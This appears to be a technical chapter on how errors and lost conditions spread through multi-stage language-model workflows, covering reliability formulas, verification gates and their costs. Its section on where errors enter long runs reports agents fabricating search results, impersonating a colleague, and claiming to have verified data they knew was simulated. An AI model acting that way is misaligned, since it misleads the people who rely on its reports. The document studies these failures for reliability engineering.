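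In ordinary office tasks, summaries often lose the conditions attached to a fact before they lose the fact itself. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations about matters such as scheduling and personnel. With a limit of 25 words, almost all the facts needed for the task survived, but restrictions such as "for the coordinator only" survived less well. Their survival score, where 1 means that every restriction survived intact, fell from about 0.80 in free summaries to 0.57.

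A condition can also stay in the text but lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next model outputs a request to send the document. Across 64 damaged handoffs, each run twice, the model selected a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the handoff once again included the full statement of what was blocked, why, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. The tasks were synthetic and some prompts encouraged downplaying the problem, so the 85.2% rate doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

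### When passing less works better

Giving every stage everything can also cause errors, because it makes the inputs long. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through a ledger, one transaction per call. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one by its number without repeating the amount. In one long conversation, the failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was short to 71% when it was longest. The alternative was to start a new conversation every five transactions, with a note from the previous conversation.

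| Transactions | Correct final balance, one conversation | Correct final balance, notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The notes worked because Anchan and Sen knew what later steps would need. Each note listed the balance, all amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions, and no cancellation involved a transaction older than those twelve.

They also give a formula for when a fresh start is worth its cost. In the simplest case, each call after the first starts from a note and handles one step, and errors increase steadily with the length of the input. Handing over then pays once

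λkL / 2 > h + λs,

where L is the number of steps, k the tokens each step adds, s the length of the note in tokens, λ the extra error per token and h the error caused by what the note leaves out. (Errors are in logarithmic units, so that they add up over the steps.) The left side is roughly the average cost of carrying the whole history, and the right side is the cost of one handoff, including reading the note. With their illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the condition becomes 0.001 × L > 0.0215, so handing over pays from 22 steps. For the real ledger they predicted a threshold of about 10, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but they ran nothing shorter than 20 and so did not test the threshold itself.

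The text accumulated over a four-stage report is too short to cause problems, but a set of annual accounts may be long enough to do so. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The model calculated as well as before but left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time. They suggest repeating the format instruction next to the question, which would be a sensible precaution when adding long accounts to the writing stage.

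Earlier outputs are often the easiest thing to cut. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) compared passing all earlier outputs with passing only the last one, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Every call also received the task. Passing only the last output improved the score in two of four comparisons, by 0.033 and 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Another model scored the results, and there were only seven runs per setting.

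Designers sometimes hide the original question on purpose. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes answering each subquestion in a separate context, partly to reduce biased reasoning. Bu and colleagues report average accuracy of 81.8% with separate contexts and 85.6% when the same model worked through the subquestions in one context. In *Researchy Questions* (2024), however, separate calls produced the highest-scoring answers to broad questions that needed long replies. Parts of a broad question can often be answered independently, unlike most steps in a calculation.

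### Measuring the interfaces in the financial report

Since no rule reliably identifies the costly interface in advance, the developer and the analyst have to measure their own.

1. The analyst collects 40 sets of accounts, including some with one-off gains, sold divisions and missing figures. For each set, she lists the points that a correct commentary must get right.
2. The developer runs the extraction stage once on each set and saves the output. He then runs the other three stages twice from that same output, first as designed and then with the accounts added to each stage's input. He also runs a single call with a carefully written prompt.
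3. The analyst marks the 120 commentaries without knowing which arrangement produced them. At three minutes each, this takes six hours.
4. They subtract. If 22 of the 40 plain commentaries are correct and 34 of the re-grounded ones, the tax is 30 points. With 200 problems, Bu and colleagues could typically measure a tax to within about 5.5 points either way. With 40 the margin is roughly 12, so a difference of two or three commentaries means little. If the single call does as well as the re-grounded workflow, they can consider dropping the stages.
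5. If the tax is large, the developer re-grounds one stage at a time: computing, then writing, then editing. Suppose re-grounding the writing stage alone gives 33 correct commentaries and the other two give 22 and 23. The writing stage is then the one missing something.
6. The analyst compares the saved extraction outputs with the accounts and notes what the writing stage lacked. She includes cases where the commentary came out right, because a later stage can sometimes make up for a damaged handoff.
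7. The developer adds a field for that information to the extraction prompt, has the computing stage pass it along unchanged, and runs the plain workflow again on new accounts. If it now does about as well as the re-grounded version, the writing stage can work without the full accounts. If not, he leaves them in its input.

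## Estimating how errors accumulate across stages

A workflow can lose information even when no stage writes anything false. Stages also make outright errors, such as extracting 440 instead of 380, and a longer workflow has more chances to make one. A designer who knows roughly how accurate each stage is can estimate how often the whole workflow will succeed, but the usual formula depends on assumptions that don't hold in real workflows.

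### The simplest model

Suppose that each stage does its job correctly with probability p, whatever happened before it, and that no stage ever corrects another's mistake. Out of 1,000 runs, about 1,000 × p are still correct after the first stage. The second stage gets a share p of those right, which leaves 1,000 × p². After n stages, the share of runs without a mistake is

pⁿ.

If every stage is right 95% of the time, the four-stage financial report comes out right about 81% of the time. A workflow with ten such stages comes out right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599), and one with twenty about 36% (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358). For a ten-stage workflow to come out right 90% of the time, each stage has to be right about 98.95% of the time (the tenth root of 0.9), or wrong about once in 95 runs.

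In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for the number of steps. A model with accuracy p on each step can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps before its chance of a flawless run falls to s. At s = 0.5, that gives 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, so small gains on short tests can correspond to large gains on long ones.

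### Errors that fall on the same cases

The formula treats errors as independent, meaning that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of failure at another. If four stages each fail on five of 100 sets of accounts, the formula gives about 81 correct commentaries. The actual number would be 95 if all four stages failed on the same five badly scanned documents, and 80 if each stage failed on a different five.

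*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general limits for a workflow whose result is right only when every stage is right. Its reliability is at most that of the weakest stage and at least 1 minus the sum of the stages' error rates. For ten stages at 95%, the range is 50% to 95%. The simple model, pⁿ, gives 60%, which is near the bottom of that range, so a workflow whose errors cluster on a few hard documents can do much better than the model predicts.

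*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements in industrial uses of language models, calls the formula an "intuition pump" and not a precise bound. It also claims that a cascade, in which one wrong assumption ruins everything after it, can make the true figure lower than pⁿ. This seems mistaken, because a cascade adds errors only to runs that already contain one, so the share of flawless runs stays the same.

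There is a version of the formula that doesn't need independence. It multiplies the accuracy of each stage *given that every earlier stage was right*. Suppose the developer goes through the 40 test accounts and finds that the extraction was correct on 36. The computing stage handled all 36 of those correctly, the writing stage 30 of the 36, and the editing stage left all 30 intact. Then

36/40 × 36/36 × 30/36 × 30/30 = 30/40,

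or 75%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) builds its guarantees for multi-stage reasoning from products of this kind. It warns that an accuracy averaged over standalone inputs need not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce. In the financial report, the writing stage may do well on tidy figures that the developer typed in and worse on real extractions with a "not found" in the middle.

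### Stages and steps of different difficulty

Using the same p for every stage hides which stage causes the most errors. If the extraction stage is right 80% of the time and the other three are each right 99% of the time, the product of the four rates is about 78%. Making the other three perfect would raise it to only 80%, while halving the extraction errors would raise it to about 87%.

The accuracy of a single step can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. By the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until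 turn 69.

Longer conversations explain part of the decline. Sinha and colleagues looked for the rest by inserting wrong totals into the history, and found that models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. In 2025, GPT-5 could already carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

How far a model gets also depends on what each step involves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed. It attributes the difference to the work per turn, because the counter only needed 1 added, while the sum needed a lookup and a two-digit addition.

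It also isn't obvious what n should count. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had models decide how to tax 40 synthetic cross-border sales. Each case required five decisions, such as which country's rules and which rate apply. Santos divided these five decisions among one, two, three or five workers, each with its own prompt, and ran every case five times.

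| Workers | Correct tax treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 77% |

The single worker came last, although it should have come first if every extra worker simply added another chance of failure. This was a small pilot, and the middle arrangements' lead over five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. Still, the results do not support the idea that accuracy falls with each additional call, and it makes more sense to count the decisions that can go wrong than to count calls.

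### Harmless errors and numerical errors

Some mistakes never reach the reader. If the extraction stage misreads last year's operating profit and the commentary discusses only revenue, the page is still correct. Aksu's limits exclude such cases, which can make a real workflow more reliable than its weakest stage.

With numbers, the harm is a matter of degree, and a different formula applies. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive it for chains of neural networks, but it holds for any stages whose outputs have a measurable distance from the correct ones:

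e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k e_(k−1).

Here e_k is the error after stage k, and e_(k−1) is the error in its input. The term ε_k is the largest error the stage introduces even when its input is correct. L_k is the largest factor by which the stage can magnify an error in its input.

Suppose the extraction stage reads the 2024 operating profit as 41 million instead of 40 million, so that e_1 = 1 million. The computing stage then divides 46 by 41 and reports growth of 12.2% instead of 15.0%. For misreadings of up to one million either way, its output moves by at most about 3 percentage points per million, so L_2 ≈ 3. Rounding to one decimal place adds at most 0.05 points, so the bound is 0.05 + 3 × 1 = 3.05 points. Misreading the 2024 revenue by the same amount, as 381 instead of 380, shifts revenue growth by only 0.3 points, so an analyst with time to check only one of the two figures should check the profit.

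Over many stages, how much each stage magnifies the error it receives matters more than the size of the individual errors. If each of ten stages adds at most 0.1 and magnifies what it receives by 1.5, the final error can reach 11.3. If each stage instead halves the error it receives, the total never exceeds 0.2. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual error may be smaller because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The bound is of little use once a stage turns numbers into words. A change of +0.1% becomes "revenue rose" and −0.1% becomes "revenue fell", so an error too small to matter in a table can reverse the meaning of the sentence.

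### Whether later stages repair the first one

Repair has a simple formula too. Santos writes the accuracy of a stage after retries as

p + (1 − p)q,

where q is the chance that the system both detects a wrong output and fixes it. A stage that is right 95% of the time needs q = 0.79 to reach the 98.95% required for ten stages. Santos applies the formula only to failures that the automatic checks can see. A revenue figure of 440 in the correct format isn't one of them.

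Detecting an error and correcting it are also different abilities, so *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) measures them at separate stages of a workflow. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models from 2025 in which error detection rates did not predict correction rates. The weakest model, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without help. The strongest, which was right 94% of the time, corrected 16.7%, perhaps because the few errors it made were the hard ones.

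Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed answers through three stages. A "planner" gave a first answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing it, and a critic answered last after seeing both. All three could read the question. The planner's first answer was wrong at these rates:

| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
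|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that most unrecovered failures begin with the planner. This is expected when the first stage attempts the whole question, but in the financial report the first stage only extracts figures. The errors that later stages removed are more informative. Two of the pipelines used GPT-4o as the planner. One also used GPT-4o in the other two roles, and the other used Claude and then Gemini.

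| Test | GPT-4o's first answers wrong | Final answers wrong, GPT-4o throughout | Final answers wrong, Claude then Gemini | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| PythonIO | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| LogiQA | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.6% |

Two more rounds of GPT-4o brought no net improvement on two of the three tests. The mixed pipeline corrected many errors but never did better than Gemini alone, so Gemini may have just answered the questions again. On LogiQA the pipeline did somewhat worse than Gemini alone, as one would expect if the earlier wrong answers sometimes misled Gemini.

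Barrak's figures also show that putting a standalone accuracy into the formula can mislead. Claude got 46% of the PythonIO questions wrong when it worked alone and 4% wrong as planner, although both jobs amount to giving a first answer. Some other difference in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or the required format, must have had a large effect.

Reading the earlier output can make repair harder. Bu and colleagues cite a study in which software tests that language models wrote alongside the code found 25% of the faults, while tests they wrote after the code found 14%.

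### Where errors enter long runs

In longer agent runs, errors also tend to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of about two thirds of the run.

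The failure most often began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42% of the runs). In 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run, and in another 11%, when an agent misread or ignored an observation. In 26 runs, a second, unrelated error also contributed to the failure, so fixing the first would not have been enough.

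One of their examples shows why counting wrong steps can understate the damage. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Then it reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Those turns were consistent with the false belief that Alex had received the question.

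In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error was available before the failure appeared. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Typically, the agents chose a different next action but kept the wrong belief.

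These numbers call for some caution. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no people annotated a sample for comparison. Claude was instructed to record the earliest error that led to the failure, which biases the results towards early origins. All the runs had failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often agents notice contradicting evidence and recover.

### How later stages treat faulty inputs

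Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, directly tested whether models accept faulty inputs. They gave 14 models three kinds of task, each with a tool, and planted errors in the tool's output.

- With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. A search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one.
- With a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the work), they summarised papers and novels. The sub-agent's summary might claim that a well-known paper used a different method.
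- With a code executor, they solved 300 arithmetic problems, and the result might be off by anything from 1% to 100%, sometimes with the wrong sign.

The *adoption rate* is how often the planted error appeared in the final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate among items the model answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
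| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Relying on a search engine for unfamiliar facts is reasonable, so the override rate is the better measure of overreliance. Without search results, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when given altered results. Models adopted the planted value in 12.6% of cases even when it made no sense, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

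The sub-agent is the closest match to an earlier workflow stage, because one model reads what another has written. When Yang and colleagues had models answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, adoption rose to 94.7%. They also built tasks that required a model to retrieve a fact and then calculate with it. The models solved more than 98% of these tasks when the returns were correct, but only 20% to 26% when both returns contained planted errors.

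The reasoning of two Qwen models, which Yang and colleagues could read in full, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs in which the models gave the planted answer. In 73% and 64% of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error warned the user, or 1.5% when one model, Muse Glimmer, was excluded. A later stage that receives only the final answer would have no sign that anything was wrong, and an error becomes harder to detect as later stages build on it.

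How an input arrives can also matter. When six of the models received the code executor's wrong calculations as information from the user instead, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Adoption of the sub-agent's summaries hardly changed (39.0% against 36.7%). A fixed workflow usually pastes the earlier output into the next prompt, so the code-executor figures may overstate how often it would adopt errors. But the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

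Santos's tax experiment supports the concern about well-formed errors. Every arrangement coped when a worker or a shared tool stopped responding, but one false record in the correct format made all of them less accurate, and accuracy fell most in the arrangements with the most workers.

### What verification prompts changed

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models. The first told the model to compare each return with its own knowledge and the task's requirements. The second told it to verify conflicting returns by using tools again, and the third told it to report any conflict and explain its answer. Each cell below gives the adoption rate for planted errors, then accuracy when the returns were correct.

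| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

When models were told to compare, their adoption of errors fell most for search and the sub-agent, but the instruction also made them reject some correct returns. Telling them to verify caused almost no loss of accuracy, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. However, it reduced adoption of search errors by only 5.4 points, and models still accepted 70% of them.

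The instruction to verify also helps only if the model has some means of checking. In the plain version of the financial report, the writing stage has none, so the instruction cannot help it catch an incorrect 440 until the developer re-grounds it. Re-grounding may not be enough, since the models in this experiment could search again or rerun a calculation and still often accepted the error.

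## Placing checks between stages

Models often accept faulty inputs even when prompted to verify them, so a designer may prefer to put a check outside the stage that uses the input. A *gate* is a check between two stages that can stop, correct or flag an intermediate output. The designer has to decide where to put the gates, who or what does the checking, and what happens when an output fails.

### The options

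The financial report workflow has three interfaces between stages. The developer could place a check at all three, at one or two of them, or only on the finished commentary. Ordinary code, another model or a person can do the checking.

After the extraction stage, code can check the format and search the accounts for each figure with very little computation, but the figure 440 passes both checks. A second model that receives the accounts can judge whether the two revenue figures are comparable, and might notice the restatement. The analyst can do that too, and she may also spot a problem nobody thought to put in the instructions.

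In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check academic citations, rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation, and model-based ones cost about a hundred times as much. When errors are rare, a checker can also raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. *HALLMARK* concludes that model-based checking is worthwhile mainly where errors are common, or where a person reviews whatever the model flags.

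When an output fails a check, the workflow can stop and wait for a person. It can also correct the output and continue, if the checker has the right answer. Or it can attach a warning and pass the output on, which is the weakest response because the next stage may ignore it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents, counts a check as verification only if the controlling program enforces the verdict.

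### One false figure, stage by stage

Suppose the extraction stage swaps two digits and gives the 2025 operating profit as 64 instead of 46.

| Stage | What its output contains | How to catch the error there |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Operating profit 64 (2025) | Compare one number with one line of the income statement |
| Compute | Operating profit 64, up 60.0% | Make the same comparison, or recalculate the percentage from the accounts |
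| Write | "Profit grew far faster than sales as the company kept its costs under control" | Work out which figures the sentence depends on, then check those |
| Edit | "A year of disciplined cost control" | The same, with no mention of profit to start from |

The writing stage has also added an explanation for a jump that never happened. Correcting 64 to 46 at this point would not remove the explanation.

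### How detection falls along a workflow

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors like this one in a similar workflow of four language models. A "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, an "analyst" computed changes and ratios, and a "writer" turned them into 300 to 500 words. A "reviewer" then checked the text for internal consistency without seeing the filings.

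The workflow ran on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with expert answers. After the first stage, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar then checked each stage's output for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o judged whether the output looked suspicious, without any reference values. A separate program compared the numbers with reference values, including the figures from before the alteration.

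| Output of | Model judge | Number matching | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came at the first interface, where raw figures became calculations. In the final output, 82 errors (23.7%) escaped both methods.

A better judge finds more errors, at least at the start of the workflow. Of five models that judged the researcher's output, the weakest found 51.4% of the errors and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. Altered dollar amounts were harder to spot than altered percentages, because a wrong amount can look reasonable. The 440 in the financial report is only 16% above the correct figure, so a judge without the accounts could easily miss it.

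Some of the decline may be harmless, because the rates count all 346 errors at every stage, even those that can no longer be found because a later stage dropped the figure from the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the workflow on another model without any checks, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report.

### What the gates changed

That second run was part of a comparison of three arrangements, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last stage, and one had a gate after each of the first three stages. The checks were code that compared numbers with reference values. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note telling the next stage to use the correct one.

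| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates made the reports far more accurate, but their rated quality was 0.51 points lower than with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute this mostly to gaps in the text. After 87 of the gates' 266 interventions, the next stage left out the false figure without putting in the right one. Only one intervention rejected a correct value. The rating covered only internal consistency, so a coherent report about a false figure could score well. Part of the difference may be chance, since reports with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the end check changed nothing in them.

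The gates' notes took effect gradually. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, but the false figure still appeared in 70.2% of the analyst's outputs, compared with 92.2% without gates. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's outputs, compared with 65.9% without gates. If a gate replaced the wrong number directly, the correction would not depend on the next stage following a note.

### Why the escape rates do not multiply

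A gate's *escape rate* is the share of errors it misses. Singh and Pawar give escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% for the three gates and multiply them to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The predicted survival was 10.6%, but the measured survival was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to the gates failing to match numbers whose format, rounding or units had changed.

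The bigger problem is that the gates mostly caught the same errors. Multiplying assumes that the second gate is as good at finding the errors the first one missed as it is at finding errors in general. In fact, the first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors and all three together caught 266. The later gates therefore found only 5 of the 85 errors that had escaped the first. Using those counts,

85/346 × 80/85 = 80/346,

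or 23.1%. Survival was lower than this, presumably because some of the uncaught figures dropped out of the text before the final report.

The third gate's 89.3% miss rate is also misleading. The gate flagged 10.7% of the planted figures, but only 24.6% were still in the writer's output when it ran, so it caught roughly four in ten of the figures it could have caught. The miss rate therefore doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. A designer can estimate what a second gate adds only by testing it on the errors that got past the first.

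### Whether timing explains the result

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their comparison does not isolate timing, because the gates could change the report and the end check could not, so any false figures the end check detected stayed in the report. An end check that could hold back a report or return it to the first stage might have done much better, since number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the final output in the detection experiment.

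The gates also had the correct figures, which a real workflow usually lacks, since a developer who already had them would not need an extraction stage. Code can search the accounts for each extracted number, but this would catch the 64 only if no other line contained it. The model judge had no reference values, so its results are closer to ordinary conditions. They still favour early checking, as the judge detected 72.0% of errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last.

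All the planted errors entered at the first stage, which favours the first gate, because a gate after extraction cannot catch mistakes made later in the writing stage. The errors were also large and artificial. Singh and Pawar did not test shifts below 5%, and a program that changes numbers at random won't produce a restatement problem. No human reviewer took part, so the experiment did not test whether an analyst would catch more errors in a list of figures than on a finished page.

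Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows by altering a stage's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. Faults in the last stage did the most damage, because no later stage could repair them. Faults in the first stage came next, and those in the middle did the least. Ro and colleagues therefore give priority to checking the last stage, then the first, then whichever middle stages combine the most inputs. With the same budget, this gave more accurate results than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random. Their checks could revise an output, so a check on the last stage could improve the result.

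The two papers are compatible. Extraction errors are easiest to catch right after extraction, and errors in the text can only be caught after it is written. For the financial report, this suggests one gate after extraction and another after writing, with little need for one after the computing stage, especially if code does the arithmetic.

### The cost of checking everything

Ro and colleagues found that a single model-based check could make a call cost up to 53 times as much and take up to 29 times as long. Extra checks sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgements. To save time, they ran the later stages during the check and discarded that work if the output failed the check. This shortened the total time, checks included, by up to 48.7%. The method wastes little work when most outputs pass, but it would be dangerous if a later stage sent an e-mail or made a payment.

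*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for checking the work of an agent that fixes software. At each checked step, the agent proposed several actions and a model chose one.

| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Only those that finish off the task (4% of steps) | 76.6% | 1.29 |

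The differences in accuracy between the checking schedules are too small to rank them. Zou and colleagues ran each schedule only once, and accuracy without any checks varied about as much from run to run. The differences in cost are much clearer. Checking every step cost more than twice as much and improved accuracy little, if at all.

### Which runs to check

A developer can also save money by checking only some of the runs. One method is to run the extraction several times and call the analyst only when the answers disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, worked out mathematically when this method fails.

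In the model, nine workers vote yes or no, and the majority decides the verdict. Each worker is wrong 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where all nine share a flawed source and are wrong far more often. In about a quarter of the cases, a checker that is wrong 2% of the time replaces the verdict with its own. The table shows how often the final verdict is wrong.

| How often a worker is wrong when the source is flawed | No checks | Checking close votes | Checking at random |
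|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% |

When the flawed source misleads the workers badly enough, their worst mistakes are unanimous, and checking close votes works worse than checking cases at random. Checking the unanimous votes first would cut the error to 6.73%. In the financial report, nine extractions could all return 440 if the five-year summary comes first in the accounts.

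The checker also has to be able to judge correctly when the source is flawed. If it is always wrong then, checking every vote in the 80% case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checking. All of these rates are invented, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### The human work inside an automatic check

People have to write the criteria for an automatic gate. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with a tool called EvalGen. A model suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for another model. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

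Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners as they graded outputs from a workflow that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

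The same would probably happen with the financial report. The analyst might start with "revenue must match the income statement", then find a company that changed its year-end, so its 2024 figure covers 15 months. The figure matches the income statement but can't be compared with 2025. She now needs another criterion, and some outputs she already approved may fail it.

A criterion can also be ambiguous without anyone noticing. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the extracted names. One meant that "#Nike" should not produce an entry, and another meant that it should appear as "Nike". Both got the same code, which looked for the hash sign and suited only the second participant. Several participants wanted to read such code and fix it themselves. They found model-based checks harder to trust, and one asked whether keeping the checks up to date would mean repeating the whole process.

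This was a small study on a task the researchers supplied, but later work has found similar problems elsewhere. In *iRULER* (2026), people wrote their own criteria for grading essays and revised the criteria as they used them. One participant said that judging the criteria and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two". *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares ratings of research ideas from two periods, using control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. It warns that a system tuned to the first set of ratings may look better only by standards people no longer hold. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a related problem, judge drift, in which an unchanged judge's verdicts stop matching what people want because the cases or policies have changed.

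Rewriting a criterion may not change a model judge's verdicts much. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for medical conversations without changing the conversations. The verdict should have flipped for every pair, but it flipped for only 16.8% with one model and 32.2% with another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without human grades made model judges agree more with each other, but not with people. So after each revision, someone has to grade a fresh sample by hand and compare those grades with the model judge's. The developers in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) did something similar for a teaching chatbot. They showed experts the model judge's ratings beside the chatbot's answers and asked whether the criteria captured what mattered.

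### When a gate is worth its cost

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for choosing between a cheap check and a better, more expensive one. The better check is worth using when

extra cost ≤ λ(1 − g)μ × (gain in catch rate),

where λ is the loss from an error, μ is how often the input is already wrong, and g is how often the next stage makes a new error of its own. The factor 1 − g is there because a clean input is no help if the next stage spoils the output anyway. They tested the rule only in simulations.

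For a single gate, a simpler version will usually do. Add the gate if

f × d × L > c.

f is the share of runs that reach the gate with an error, and d is the share of those errors that are both caught at the gate and fixed. L is the average loss from leaving such an error in, including cases where it does no harm. The cost per run, c, includes handling alarms and keeping the criteria up to date.

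Suppose the workflow produces 1,000 commentaries a year, and a faulty one costs €200 on average. Extraction is wrong in 10% of runs, and the writing stage introduces a fault into one in six of the commentaries that have correct figures. The analyst's time costs €60 an hour, and she spends five minutes on each alarm. The catch rates are guesses.

| Check, in order | Faulty runs reaching it | Caught and fixed | Loss avoided | Cost |
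|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, after extraction | 100 | 40 | €8,000 | €250 |
| Model with the accounts, after extraction | 60 | 30 | €6,000 | €1,200 |
| Analyst, after extraction | 30 | 20 | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| Analyst, on the finished page | 175 | 100 | €20,000 | €10,000 |

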